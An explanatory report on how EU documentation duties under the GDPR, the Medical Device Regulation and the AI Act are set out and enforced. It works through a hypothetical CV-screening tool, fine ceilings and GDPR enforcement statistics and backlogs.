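# How Documentation Duties Are Enforced: The GDPR, Medical Device Rules and the EU AI Act

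## What do the three laws require companies to write down?

European Union law requires many companies to keep written proof that they follow the rules. A pacemaker manufacturer must keep a file on how it designed and tested the device, and an online shop must keep records of what it does with its customers' data. Lawyers call these documentation duties. A company that treats personal data with great care can still break the law if it never wrote down what it was doing. A stand-alone documentation fine is one that an authority imposes only for missing or defective documents, with no other breach. Three EU laws impose documentation duties on firms that handle personal data, make medical devices, or build or use artificial intelligence.

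The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds organisations in the EU that handle personal data, and many outside it that sell to people there or track them. Under the law, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, such as a payroll firm, handles data on a controller's behalf. A national data protection authority enforces the law in each member state.

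The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has applied since 26 May 2021. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, with lighter ones for importers and distributors. Before a device goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment to check that it meets the law. Manufacturers assess most low-risk devices themselves, while all other devices need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess other firms' products. National authorities monitor devices once they are on the market.

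The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It mainly binds the provider, who develops an AI system or model (or has one developed) and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses a system professionally. The heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI that is, or protects, a product regulated under Annex I. A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on the market, supervises most AI systems. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products.

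The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2028 for regulated products, and it changed a few of the required documents. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

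### The GDPR's documents

The GDPR's general rule is accountability. Under Article 5(2), a controller must follow the law's principles (such as collecting data for stated purposes, keeping no more than necessary and deleting it in time) and be able to prove that it does. The article doesn't prescribe a form of proof. If an authority asks why a firm keeps rejected job applications for four years, the firm must be able to show its reason. Failing to do so counts against it, even if four years might have been defensible. Other articles require specific documents.

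The record of processing (Article 30) is an inventory of the ways an organisation uses personal data. For each use, the controller notes the purpose, the groups of people and kinds of data involved, the recipients, and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it adds deletion deadlines and a general description of its security measures. Processors keep a shorter record, organised by the controllers they work for.

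The data protection impact assessment, or DPIA (Article 35), is a written risk analysis that a controller must complete before using data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. It must describe the planned use, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the people concerned and list the measures to address those risks. If the risk stays high despite those measures, the controller must consult the authority and hand over the assessment (Article 36). Otherwise, people outside the organisation may never see it.

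A controller that hires a processor needs a written contract with it (GDPR Article 28). The contract sets out the subject, duration and purpose of the work and the kinds of data involved. It also requires the processor to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, delete or return it when the work ends, and allow audits.

Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires controllers to keep a register of every personal data breach, with its facts, its effects and what they did about it. They must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The register includes unreported breaches so that the authority can later check whether the controller was right not to report them.

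Small organisations get some relief, but only from keeping the record of processing. *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, from the EDPB (the board of national authorities), explains that the exemption long covered organisations with fewer than 250 employees, except in certain cases. One exception was any processing that is more than occasional. Even running a payroll falls into that category, so few firms could rely on the exemption. In 2025 the Commission proposed raising the threshold to 750 employees. Parliament and Council went further, and *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, puts the new limit at 1,000, with an exception only for processing that is likely to create a high risk. Other GDPR duties may also change. In May 2026 governments were still negotiating a separate package that would amend the GDPR again, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for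 a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

### The medical device file

An MDR manufacturer puts most of its proof in one place, the technical documentation, or technical file: the written record of how it designed and tested the product and keeps it safe. Annex II of the MDR sets out the contents:

- a description of the device, with its intended purpose, intended patients, risk class, variants and earlier generations
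- the labels and instructions for use, in the languages of the countries of sale
- the design stages and manufacturing processes, and the sites where they take place, including suppliers' sites
- a demonstration that the device meets each applicable safety and performance requirement in Annex I of the MDR, with the standards the manufacturer used
- the benefit-risk analysis and the results of risk management
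- the evidence from testing, which runs from laboratory and software tests to the clinical evaluation

Annex III also covers the period after sale. The manufacturer must have a plan for collecting and analysing complaints, incidents and other experience with the device, and must write periodic reports on what it finds. It must keep the file for ten years after the last device goes on the market, or fifteen for implants.

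Authorities can demand the file, and for devices above the lowest class, a notified body reads at least part of it. Patients and doctors get the label and the instructions. For implants and the highest risk class, the manufacturer must also write a summary of safety and clinical performance for publication.

### The AI Act's files and notices

The AI Act borrows the technical file from product safety law. Under Article 11 the provider of a high-risk system must draw up the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It has to be good enough for an authority or notified body to judge from it whether the system complies. Annex IV lists nine elements:

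1. a general description, including the intended purpose, the version and the hardware
2. the development process: design choices, what the system optimises for, any third-party models, the origin of the training data, computing resources, human oversight, cybersecurity, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
3. the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
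4. the reasons why the chosen performance metrics suit the system
5. the risk management system
6. changes over the system's life
7. the harmonised standards the provider applied
8. a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for compliance
9. the plan for monitoring the system after sale

The seventh element depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards cited in the EU's Official Journal that give those who follow them a presumption of compliance. A provider with no such standard to cite must describe in detail how it meets each requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, counts one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Providers drafting their files now therefore have to explain much that they could later cover by citing a standard.

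Article 18 requires the provider to keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, along with the written policies of its quality management system and the declaration of conformity. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no outsider reads these documents before sale. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality system, examines the file, and verifies that the development process matches what the file describes. A notified body takes part in the assessment of some biometric systems and of products, such as many medical devices, whose own rules already require one.

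Smaller providers may present the nine elements in a simplified form. The 2024 text offered this to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the Omnibus extended it to "small mid-caps". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the 2025 definition of that term covers companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. The GDPR's new limit of 1,000 employees does not apply here. Notified bodies must accept the simplified form, which the Commission has to supply but does not seem to have published yet.

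Makers of medical AI write a single file that satisfies both the medical device rules and the AI Act. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product rules protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that some of the Act's requirements can stop applying to those products. The Commission may limit Article 11, which requires technical documentation, so the AI part of a medical device file could be shorter than Annex IV would otherwise require.

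Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, including keeping two files. The first, under Annex XI, is for the AI Office and national authorities. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, design choices, training methods, the data and how the provider obtained it, the computing power used, and energy consumption. The AI Office can obtain this file through a formal request for information under Article 91. The second file, under Annex XII, is for firms that want to build on the model. It repeats the general description but contains much less about training, and adds practical details such as the maximum size of inputs and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also include their evaluation results and adversarial testing in the first file. Open-source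 providers outside that group are exempt from both requirements.

Every provider must publish a summary of the content used to train its model. The summary must follow an AI Office template and give the main data sources by type and, for scraped material, the most heavily used web domains. The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", a standard well short of listing individual works.

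Article 50 concerns notices to the public, and it reaches systems that are not high-risk:

- Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way.
- Deployers must tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is at work on them.
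- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

### One CV-screening tool under three laws

Suppose Cadrille, a Lyon company with 60 employees, sells Tamis, a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Tamis runs on a large language model that Cadrille licenses from a bigger firm. A private freight company in Rotterdam with 3,000 staff uses Tamis to choose whom to interview.

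Under the GDPR, the freight company is the controller and has most of the documentation duties. It enters the screening in its record of processing and signs a processor contract with Cadrille. It also logs any breach. It almost certainly needs a DPIA, because Article 35 requires one for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. Cadrille keeps its own processor's record even though it has only 60 employees, because the new exemption does not cover high-risk processing such as ranking job applicants. If Cadrille also uses the applications to improve its product for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and has to justify it separately.

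The MDR requires nothing of either company, because sorting applicants is not a medical purpose. It would apply to Cadrille if it sold a module that analysed heart traces from pre-employment check-ups and flagged signs of disease for the company doctor. Cadrille would then be a device manufacturer and would need a technical file under Annexes II and III, which a notified body would very probably have to review.

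Under the AI Act, Tamis is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Article 6(3) lets a provider argue that its system is not high-risk because it only does narrow or preparatory work, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, as Tamis does when it scores candidates on their likely performance. The high-risk rules start in December 2027, but they won't apply to systems already on sale by then, such as Tamis, until their design changes significantly. Once Cadrille makes such a change, it must prepare the full Annex IV file, though it may use the simplified form. The file must cover the licensed model, which Cadrille will describe using the model provider's Annex XII information. If Tamis includes a chatbot that interviews candidates, the Article 50 notice is already required.

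The freight company's duties as deployer begin at the same point but are lighter. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell workers' representatives and affected staff before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell applicants that such a system is helping to decide about them. It must also use Cadrille's instructions when it writes its DPIA under the GDPR, so an employer with a poor manual will struggle to write a good risk analysis. A city council using Tamis would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register its use of the system, and enter summaries of that assessment and of its DPIA in the EU database.

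| Document | Who writes it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of processing | Freight company and Cadrille | Data protection authority, on request |
| DPIA | Freight company | Data protection authority, on request |
| Processor contract | Both | Both parties; data protection authority, on request |
| Breach register | Freight company | Data protection authority, on request |
| Technical file (Annex IV) | Cadrille | Market surveillance authority, on request |
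| Instructions for use | Cadrille | Freight company; the public, through the EU database |
| Declaration of conformity | Cadrille | The public, through the EU database |
| Model file (Annex XI) | Model provider | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Integration file (Annex XII) | Model provider | Cadrille and other firms building on the model |
| Training-data summary | Model provider | The public |

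The instructions for use reveal more than anything else the public gets, because the provider must declare the system's accuracy in them. A journalist will be able to look up the accuracy Cadrille declares for Tamis, but not the test reports behind the figure. Under the Omnibus, a provider that claims its Annex III system is not high-risk must still register it and name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds. The provider keeps its full reasoning on file and gives it to an authority on request.

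Under the 2026 changes, an equality body investigating a complaint that Tamis ranks women lower must ask the market surveillance authority for the technical file, and the authority gets it from Cadrille if it does not already hold it. The equality body can still use any powers it has under other laws to question the companies directly. The rejected applicant cannot see the technical file, but under Article 15 of the GDPR she can ask the freight company for her own data and, if the decision was fully automated, for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

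## How does a missing document lead to a penalty?

None of the three laws punishes a missing document automatically. Someone has to notice the gap first, and the consequences depend on who does. A notified body can refuse a certificate because the technical file is incomplete. A regulator may find the gap when it inspects a company after a complaint or an accident, or when it demands a document and gets no proper answer. A regulator already investigating something more serious can add the missing document to the charges. Customers can also refuse to buy until they have seen the paperwork. Notified bodies and customers cannot impose fines, but their refusals can cost a company more than a fine would.

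### Review before sale

This route matters most for medical devices. If the evidence in the technical file falls short and the manufacturer can't supply more, the notified body refuses the certificate. Without it, the manufacturer may not use the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU rules, and so can't lawfully sell the device. This gives the manufacturer a financial reason to fill the gap without a regulator having to look for it.

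Under Article 56 of the MDR, this control continues after the first sale. A certificate lasts at most five years, and renewal requires a new assessment. If the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the manufacturer corrects the problem by a set deadline.

The AI Act works the same way for the minority of high-risk systems that need an outside assessment. Tamis isn't one of them, so nobody can withhold a certificate from Cadrille. The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment needed by the systems it supervises, but the AI Office must give the work to notified bodies at the provider's expense, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

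The GDPR has no general review before processing starts. The closest equivalent is the Article 36 consultation, which is required when a DPIA shows that a high risk remains. The authority then has eight weeks to respond, or up to fourteen in complex cases, and it can forbid the processing. But the controller judges whether the remaining risk is high, and a firm that hasn't written a DPIA doesn't reach this stage.

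### Inspection after a complaint, breach or accident

All three laws allow regulators to inspect on their own initiative, but an outside event often prompts them. Under the GDPR, people can complain about how an organisation handles their data, and organisations must report many data breaches themselves. Article 58 lets the authority demand information, carry out an audit and enter the premises. The record of processing and the breach register are obvious documents to ask for. If they are missing, the authority can issue a reprimand, order the organisation to comply by a deadline, or restrict or ban the processing. It can also impose a fine, either in addition to these measures or instead of them.

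Medical device manufacturers must report serious incidents, and the national authority can then examine the technical file. If it finds that a device breaks the rules but poses no unacceptable risk, it must give the manufacturer a reasonable period to comply. If the manufacturer doesn't, the authority restricts sales or has the device withdrawn or recalled.

Under the AI Act, anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 74 gives the authority full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and checks based on the documentation and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A provider with good documentation therefore has a better chance of keeping its code private. Similarly, under Article 77, equality bodies and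 other authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system if the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were infringed.

Article 83 of the AI Act deals specifically with paperwork, under the heading of formal non-compliance. The European Commission's *Article 83*, a page with the official text, lists seven findings that trigger it:

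- the CE marking is missing
- the provider has used the CE marking improperly
- the EU declaration of conformity is missing
- the declaration contains errors
- the provider hasn't registered the system in the EU database
- the provider hasn't appointed an authorised representative where it needs one
- technical documentation is not available

The authority doesn't need to show that the system is dangerous. It must require the provider to end the non-compliance, and it may set a deadline. If the non-compliance persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales, or make sure the provider withdraws or recalls the system. For software, a recall can mean disabling it for customers who already use it.

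Once the high-risk rules apply to Tamis, the French authority might ask Cadrille for its Annex IV file and find that none exists. Under Article 83, Cadrille gets time to write one and can go on selling Tamis if it does so. Article 83 contains no fine, but providers must draw up and keep the file, and Article 99 allows fines for breaching provider obligations. Neither article requires the authority to wait for the deadline to pass before fining, so in principle it could set a deadline and impose a fine at the same time. How often that happens will depend partly on national penalty rules, which may also provide for warnings.

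The wording leaves a gap, because an incorrect declaration counts as formal non-compliance, but the only listed fault for the technical file is that it is "not available". To act on a file that exists but is poor, an authority would have to use a different power, such as Article 79, which covers systems that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under that article, the authority checks the system against all the Act's requirements, and if it finds a breach, the provider has at most 15 working days to correct it. If the provider does not, the authority can ban the system nationally. Unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must act too.

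These AI Act procedures may not apply to medical AI. Where a product law such as the MDR already has procedures that protect people equally well, authorities use those instead.

### A formal demand for documents

Once a regulator formally demands a document, the company can commit a separate offence by answering late, falsely or not at all, even if its underlying conduct was lawful.

Under the GDPR, failing to keep a record of processing falls into the lower tier of fines. Denying the authority access to information it is entitled to under Article 58, or disobeying its orders, falls into the upper tier, where the maximum is twice as high. A firm with no record therefore risks a larger fine by stalling than by admitting that it has none.

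Under the MDR, if a manufacturer fails to cooperate or provides incomplete or incorrect documents, the authority can restrict sales of the device, withdraw it or recall it to protect patients. These measures can last until the authority receives proper documents.

Under the AI Act, giving a national authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is an offence with its own, relatively low maximum fine. That offence doesn't cover failing to reply. But providers of high-risk systems must demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, and the maximum fine for breaching that duty is higher. A provider could therefore be fined more for ignoring a request than for answering it misleadingly. The difference may matter little in practice, because a provider that conceals a defect also risks a fine for the defect.

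The AI Office has its own procedure for the AI systems it supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. It can send a simple request for information, which the company may ignore, though any answer must be correct. It can also demand the information by a binding formal decision. If the company still doesn't provide it, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, calculated on turnover, 73 days of delay would cost the company 1% of its annual turnover.

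For general-purpose models, the process can go through five steps:

1. The AI Office may begin with an informal "structured dialogue" with the provider.
2. Under Article 91 the Commission requests the model file or other information. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.
3. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to demand access to the source code and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.
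4. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that the provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Before a fine under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before imposing a fine. Refusing an information request is enough, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* for the technology news site The Next Web. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

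Sometimes a company further up the supply chain holds the missing information. If the French authority can't finish investigating Tamis because it lacks information about the licensed model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

### A charge added to a larger case

Regulators can easily prove that a document is missing, because the company either produces it or doesn't. This makes it convenient to add the violation to a case about something else.

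The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) give the example of a data broker that, without a legal basis, collects shoppers' purchase histories from dozens of retailers to predict their behaviour, including how they will vote. The broker also decides to leave the new activity out of its record of processing, not to inform the people concerned, and to ignore their requests for access.

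The Board treats all this as one course of conduct. Under Article 83(3) of the GDPR, the total fine for linked infringements can't exceed the maximum for the most serious one, here the unlawful collection. The missing record doesn't raise that maximum, but the authority must still find that it was an infringement by the broker and take it into account when setting the fine.

Unrelated failings get separate fines. In another of the Board's examples, an inspection finds inadequate procedures for website security, a failure to tell staff how their data is used, and an unreported breach involving suppliers' data. The authority fines each one, and no single maximum applies to the total, although it must still be proportionate.

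Article 99 of the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's cap, but authorities must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. If the Dutch data protection authority had fined the freight company over its use of Tamis, the market surveillance authority would have to weigh that fine before imposing its own. The MDR leaves the matter to national law.

### Customers who ask for the file

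Buyers often have their own legal reasons to ask for documents. Under the GDPR, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a processor must give its customer the information needed to show that it meets its obligations. The freight company can therefore ask Cadrille for proof of its security measures before signing.

Importers of medical devices must check for the CE marking and the declaration of conformity, and hospitals can make a valid certificate a condition of purchase. Importers of high-risk AI systems must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, and distributors must check for the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Authorities can fine importers and distributors for skipping these checks, so a careful reseller will refuse a product with missing documents.

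A company that only uses a high-risk AI system has fewer rights. It is entitled to the instructions for use but not to the Annex IV file, so it would have to negotiate for more. Cadrille has a stronger position with its language model supplier, because Article 89 lets firms that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office, with reasons, if they believe its provider has broken the rules. Missing Annex XII information would be an obvious ground for complaint. The Omnibus also added fines for suppliers that fail to give providers of high-risk systems the information and technical access they need.

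It's hard to know how much this pressure achieves, because there is no public decision to count when a buyer chooses another supplier.

### How high the fines can go

The GDPR and the AI Act set maximum fines for the whole EU. Article 113 of the MDR only requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the amounts differ by country.

Both the GDPR and the AI Act normally cap fines at the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized enterprises, Article 99 of the AI Act uses the lower of the two. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, which prints the amended article, shows that the Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps for the breaches in the table below.

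Suppose Cadrille's turnover is €40 million and the freight company's is €2 billion. The table shows what each ceiling would be for companies of those sizes, whether or not the duty applies to them.

| Breach | Ceiling | Turnover of €40 million | Turnover of €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: no record of processing, DPIA, processor contract or breach register | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €40 million |
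| GDPR: refusing the authority access, or disobeying its order | €20 million or 4% | €20 million | €80 million |
| MDR: any breach | Set by each member state | Varies | Varies |
| AI Act: breach of a provider's or deployer's obligations, including the technical file and public notices | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 million | €60 million |
| AI Act: incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a national authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | €0.4 million | €20 million |
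| AI Act: breach by a general-purpose model provider, including an unanswered request | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €60 million |

If Cadrille failed to write the Annex IV file, the fine would be limited to the lower of €15 million and 3% of its turnover (€1.2 million). For a misleading answer, the limit would be 1%, or €0.4 million. The GDPR has no such rule for small firms, so the higher limit applies. If Cadrille failed to keep its processor's record, 2% of its turnover would be only €0.8 million, so the limit would be €10 million. That is a quarter of its annual turnover and more than eight times the limit for the Annex IV file, which takes far more work to write.

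For the freight company, the percentages all exceed the fixed sums. A missing DPIA could cost it up to €40 million under the GDPR. Under the AI Act, failing to keep the system's logs could cost up to €60 million, and giving the market surveillance authority a misleading answer could cost up to €20 million.

Cadrille's protection depends on its size. A firm that outgrows the definition of a small mid-cap immediately moves from the lower limit to the higher one. With a turnover of €150 million, a small mid-cap faces a fine of at most €4.5 million for a missing file, while a firm just outside the definition faces up to €15 million.

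The protection also doesn't cover makers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101* has no lower ceiling for small firms, so a model provider of Cadrille's size could face a fine of €15 million, more than a third of its turnover. But the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

### Why a ceiling says little about the actual fine

The maximum fine does not show how likely a company is to be fined. An authority may never ask for a particular company's file, and if it does, it can issue an order or a reprimand instead.

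When authorities do impose a fine, they rarely start near the maximum. The GDPR sets no minimum fine, and the European Data Protection Board recommends a starting point based on how serious the infringement is: up to 10% of the maximum for a minor one, 10 to 20% for one of medium seriousness, and 20 to 100% for a serious one. If an authority considered Cadrille's missing record minor, it would start at no more than €1 million. If it considered the freight company's missing DPIA to be of medium seriousness, it would start between €4 million and €8 million.

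The authority can then reduce the starting amount for a firm with a small turnover, but it doesn't have to, according to *EDPB publishes guidance on calculating GDPR fines* (2022), a post about the draft guidelines on the law blog Data Protection Report. After that, it raises or lowers the figure based on factors such as past infringements and cooperation. For some types of infringement, it may instead impose a fixed amount. Most GDPR fines for missing documents alone have been far below the maximum.

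The circumstances of an infringement can matter more than which document is missing. The Board's factors include how many people the infringement affected, how long it lasted, whether it was deliberate and how sensitive the data was. The Board also allows authorities to give more weight to processing that evaluates people or involves a large imbalance of power, such as processing by an employer. A missing DPIA for software that ranks thousands of job applicants would probably count as more serious than a missing entry for a newsletter list.

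Article 99 of the AI Act has a similar list of factors, and it requires member states to consider whether a small firm could survive the penalty. Each member state also decides whether, and how much, its authorities may fine public bodies. A city council using Tamis could therefore face a large fine in one country and none in another.

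## How long did GDPR enforcement take to start, and how large is the backlog?

National authorities imposed the first GDPR fines within about four months of the law taking effect on 25 May 2018. Fines against the largest technology companies took much longer, mostly because authorities from several countries have a say in those cases. Nobody publishes an EU-wide count of unresolved complaints, so any estimate of the backlog relies on partial figures.

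### From €4,800 to €1.2 billion

The early fines came from domestic cases and were mostly small. In September 2018, Austria's authority fined a betting shop €4,800 because its security camera also filmed the pavement. By October, Portugal's authority had fined a hospital near Lisbon €400,000 for giving too many staff access to patient files.

The French authority, CNIL, issued the first large fine on 21 January 2019, against Google for €50 million. CNIL found that Google hadn't explained clearly how it used people's data for personalised advertising and had no valid consent for it. Campaign groups had filed the complaints in the GDPR's first days, so the case took less than eight months.

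CNIL was quick partly because it acted alone. Normally a company that operates across the EU answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. Google's European headquarters were in Dublin, but CNIL found that the Irish office didn't yet decide how Google used this data, so CNIL had no lead authority to wait for.

Ireland leads most cases against big technology companies, and its first decision in one took almost two years. Twitter reported a data breach in January 2019, and the Irish authority opened an inquiry the same month. On 15 December 2020 the authority announced a €450,000 fine against Twitter for reporting the breach late and documenting it poorly.

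Luxembourg issued the first fine above €500 million in July 2021, when it fined Amazon €746 million. The Irish authority's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in May 2023, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, was still the largest in the latest count, from January 2026. In the table, the time runs from the complaints for the Google and Amazon cases, and from the opening of the inquiry for the Irish cases.

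| Date | Event | Months since the GDPR took effect | Months since the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Austria fines a betting shop €4,800 | 4 | – |
| January 2019 | France fines Google €50 million | 8 | 8 |
| December 2020 | Ireland fines Twitter €450,000 | 31 | 23 |
| July 2021 | Luxembourg fines Amazon €746 million | 38 | 38 |
| May 2023 | Ireland fines Meta €1.2 billion | 60 | 33 |
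| April 2025 | Ireland fines TikTok €530 million | 83 | 43 |
| January 2026 | Total reported fines reach €7.1 billion | 92 | – |

The later cases weren't faster. The TikTok case, about data transfers to China, took almost twice as long as the Twitter case, although the Irish authority had far more staff and experience by then.

### What the totals count

The €7.1 billion comes from DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which counts only the fines that authorities in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have made public. Companies may owe less than this total because of successful appeals. Ireland accounts for €4.04 billion of it. The yearly sum peaked at €1.78 billion in the twelve months from late January 2023, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and Data Breach Report 2024* (2024), and has been about €1.2 billion in each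 of the two years since.

Those sums are uneven, according to the authorities' own figures. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 2,161 fines for 2025, worth €1.161 billion in its table and €1.146 billion in its text. Ireland and France imposed 88 of these fines, which made up 88% of the total value. Slovakia imposed the most, 542, averaging about €865 each.

The French share also needs correcting because French totals may include fines under other privacy rules, according to DLA Piper. In 2025, CNIL fined Google €325 million and Shein €150 million over cookies and similar practices. Without those two fines, the year's total would be below €700 million.

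Another measure of enforcement is the share of cases that end in a fine. *Data Protection Day* (2025), by the campaign group noyb, puts the average at 1.3% for 2018 to 2023, counting both complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves. Slovakia had the highest rate (6.84%) and the Netherlands the lowest (0.03%), with Ireland at 0.26%.

The average is plausible. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion, from May 2018 to late 2023, along with more than 100,000 complaints a year and over 20,000 own-initiative investigations. Dividing the fines by the complaints and investigations over that period gives a little over 1%. But this rate doesn't measure how often lawbreakers escape punishment, because the cases include complaints that were trivial, unfounded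 or still open, and one fine can answer many complaints about the same company. Noyb's comparison with Spain's 3.7 million speeding tickets in 2022 is also weak, because a speed camera establishes the facts instantly.

### How large is the backlog?

The Commission also reports the median time authorities take to handle a complaint, which ranges from one month in Denmark to twelve in the slowest countries. These medians cover only closed complaints, because the questionnaire behind them, reproduced in EDPB (2023), asked only about those. A complaint left unanswered for four years doesn't raise the median until the authority closes it. Quick, simple complaints also outnumber the large cases, which keeps the median low. This explains why Ireland's median is only three months, which otherwise seems inconsistent with the table above.

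Evidence about open cases is patchier. In August 2020 noyb filed 101 near-identical complaints about websites that sent visitors' data to Google or Meta in the United States. Three years later, noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023) still listed 73 as pending. The complaints were part of a coordinated campaign on a difficult legal question, so they probably overstate the delay for an ordinary complaint. Still, dozens of authorities faced the same question and left most of the cases open.

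By 3 November 2023, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had recorded 2,397 entries in the central register of cross-border cases, which had led to 1,436 draft decisions and 990 final ones. About 450 drafts therefore had no final decision, and other cases had never reached a draft. One entry can cover several complaints, or none, so the register doesn't show how many people were waiting. The Commission describes all 990 final decisions as findings of infringement, but the Board's text does not.

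Output has since risen. The EDPB counted 572 final decisions in 2025, a monthly rate about three times the average for the first five and a half years. The register also gained more cases, 414 in 2025 compared with 350 the year before, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*.

### Why the large cases take years

The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft. If it doesn't, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, normally within one month and at most within two. The lead authority then has a month to issue the final decision.

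These deadlines all fall after the draft decision. The GDPR set no time limit for the investigation itself, which was the longest part of the Twitter case. It took sixteen months to get from the start of the inquiry to the draft, and seven more for objections, the Board's ruling and the final decision. Each country also follows its own administrative procedure, so authorities have disagreed about when to involve the others and what to share with them.

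Disputes slow the biggest cases in particular. Authorities had reported 289 formal objections by the time of the Commission's report, more than a third of them from Germany. The Board had issued only nine binding decisions to resolve disputes, and each required the lead authority to change its draft. In the Meta case, the Irish draft contained no fine, and the Board's ruling led to a fine of €1.2 billion, the largest under the GDPR.

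The EDPB issued no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it presents as progress towards consensus. That may be right, but authorities might also have dropped objections to avoid a slow and expensive procedure, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Of the possible causes, the authorities stress staff shortages most. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on 70 interviews with staff at authorities in all 27 member states. It also cites the Board's 2023 data, in which 20 authorities called their funding insufficient and 23 said they had too few staff. The interviewees described backlogs, burnout and IT specialists who left for better-paid jobs once the authority had trained them. FRA didn't check their statements, and staff have a reason to say their authority needs more money.

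The numbers partly support them. In 2022 Italy's authority received 30,880 complaints and had the equivalent of 148 full-time staff, or about 209 complaints per staff member. Germany's authorities together had about 31 per staff member. Countries don't all count complaints the same way, and staff have other duties, but a gap that wide must affect what an authority can do.

The backlog also affects which cases an authority takes up. The GDPR requires an answer to every complaint, even a petty one, so complaints come first. Some of the officials FRA interviewed said this left them unable to start investigations of their own. This matters for documentation duties because customers rarely know when a company has no record of processing, so an authority usually has to check for itself.

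More money doesn't guarantee more fines, however. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines, according to Noyb. In 2023 it spent almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines. Noyb concludes that the authorities lack the will to act. Ireland's record doesn't clearly fit either explanation, a lack of money or a lack of will. Its staff grew from 145 in 2020 to 220 in 2023, and it imposed its largest fines in the same period, but some of them only after the Board intervened.

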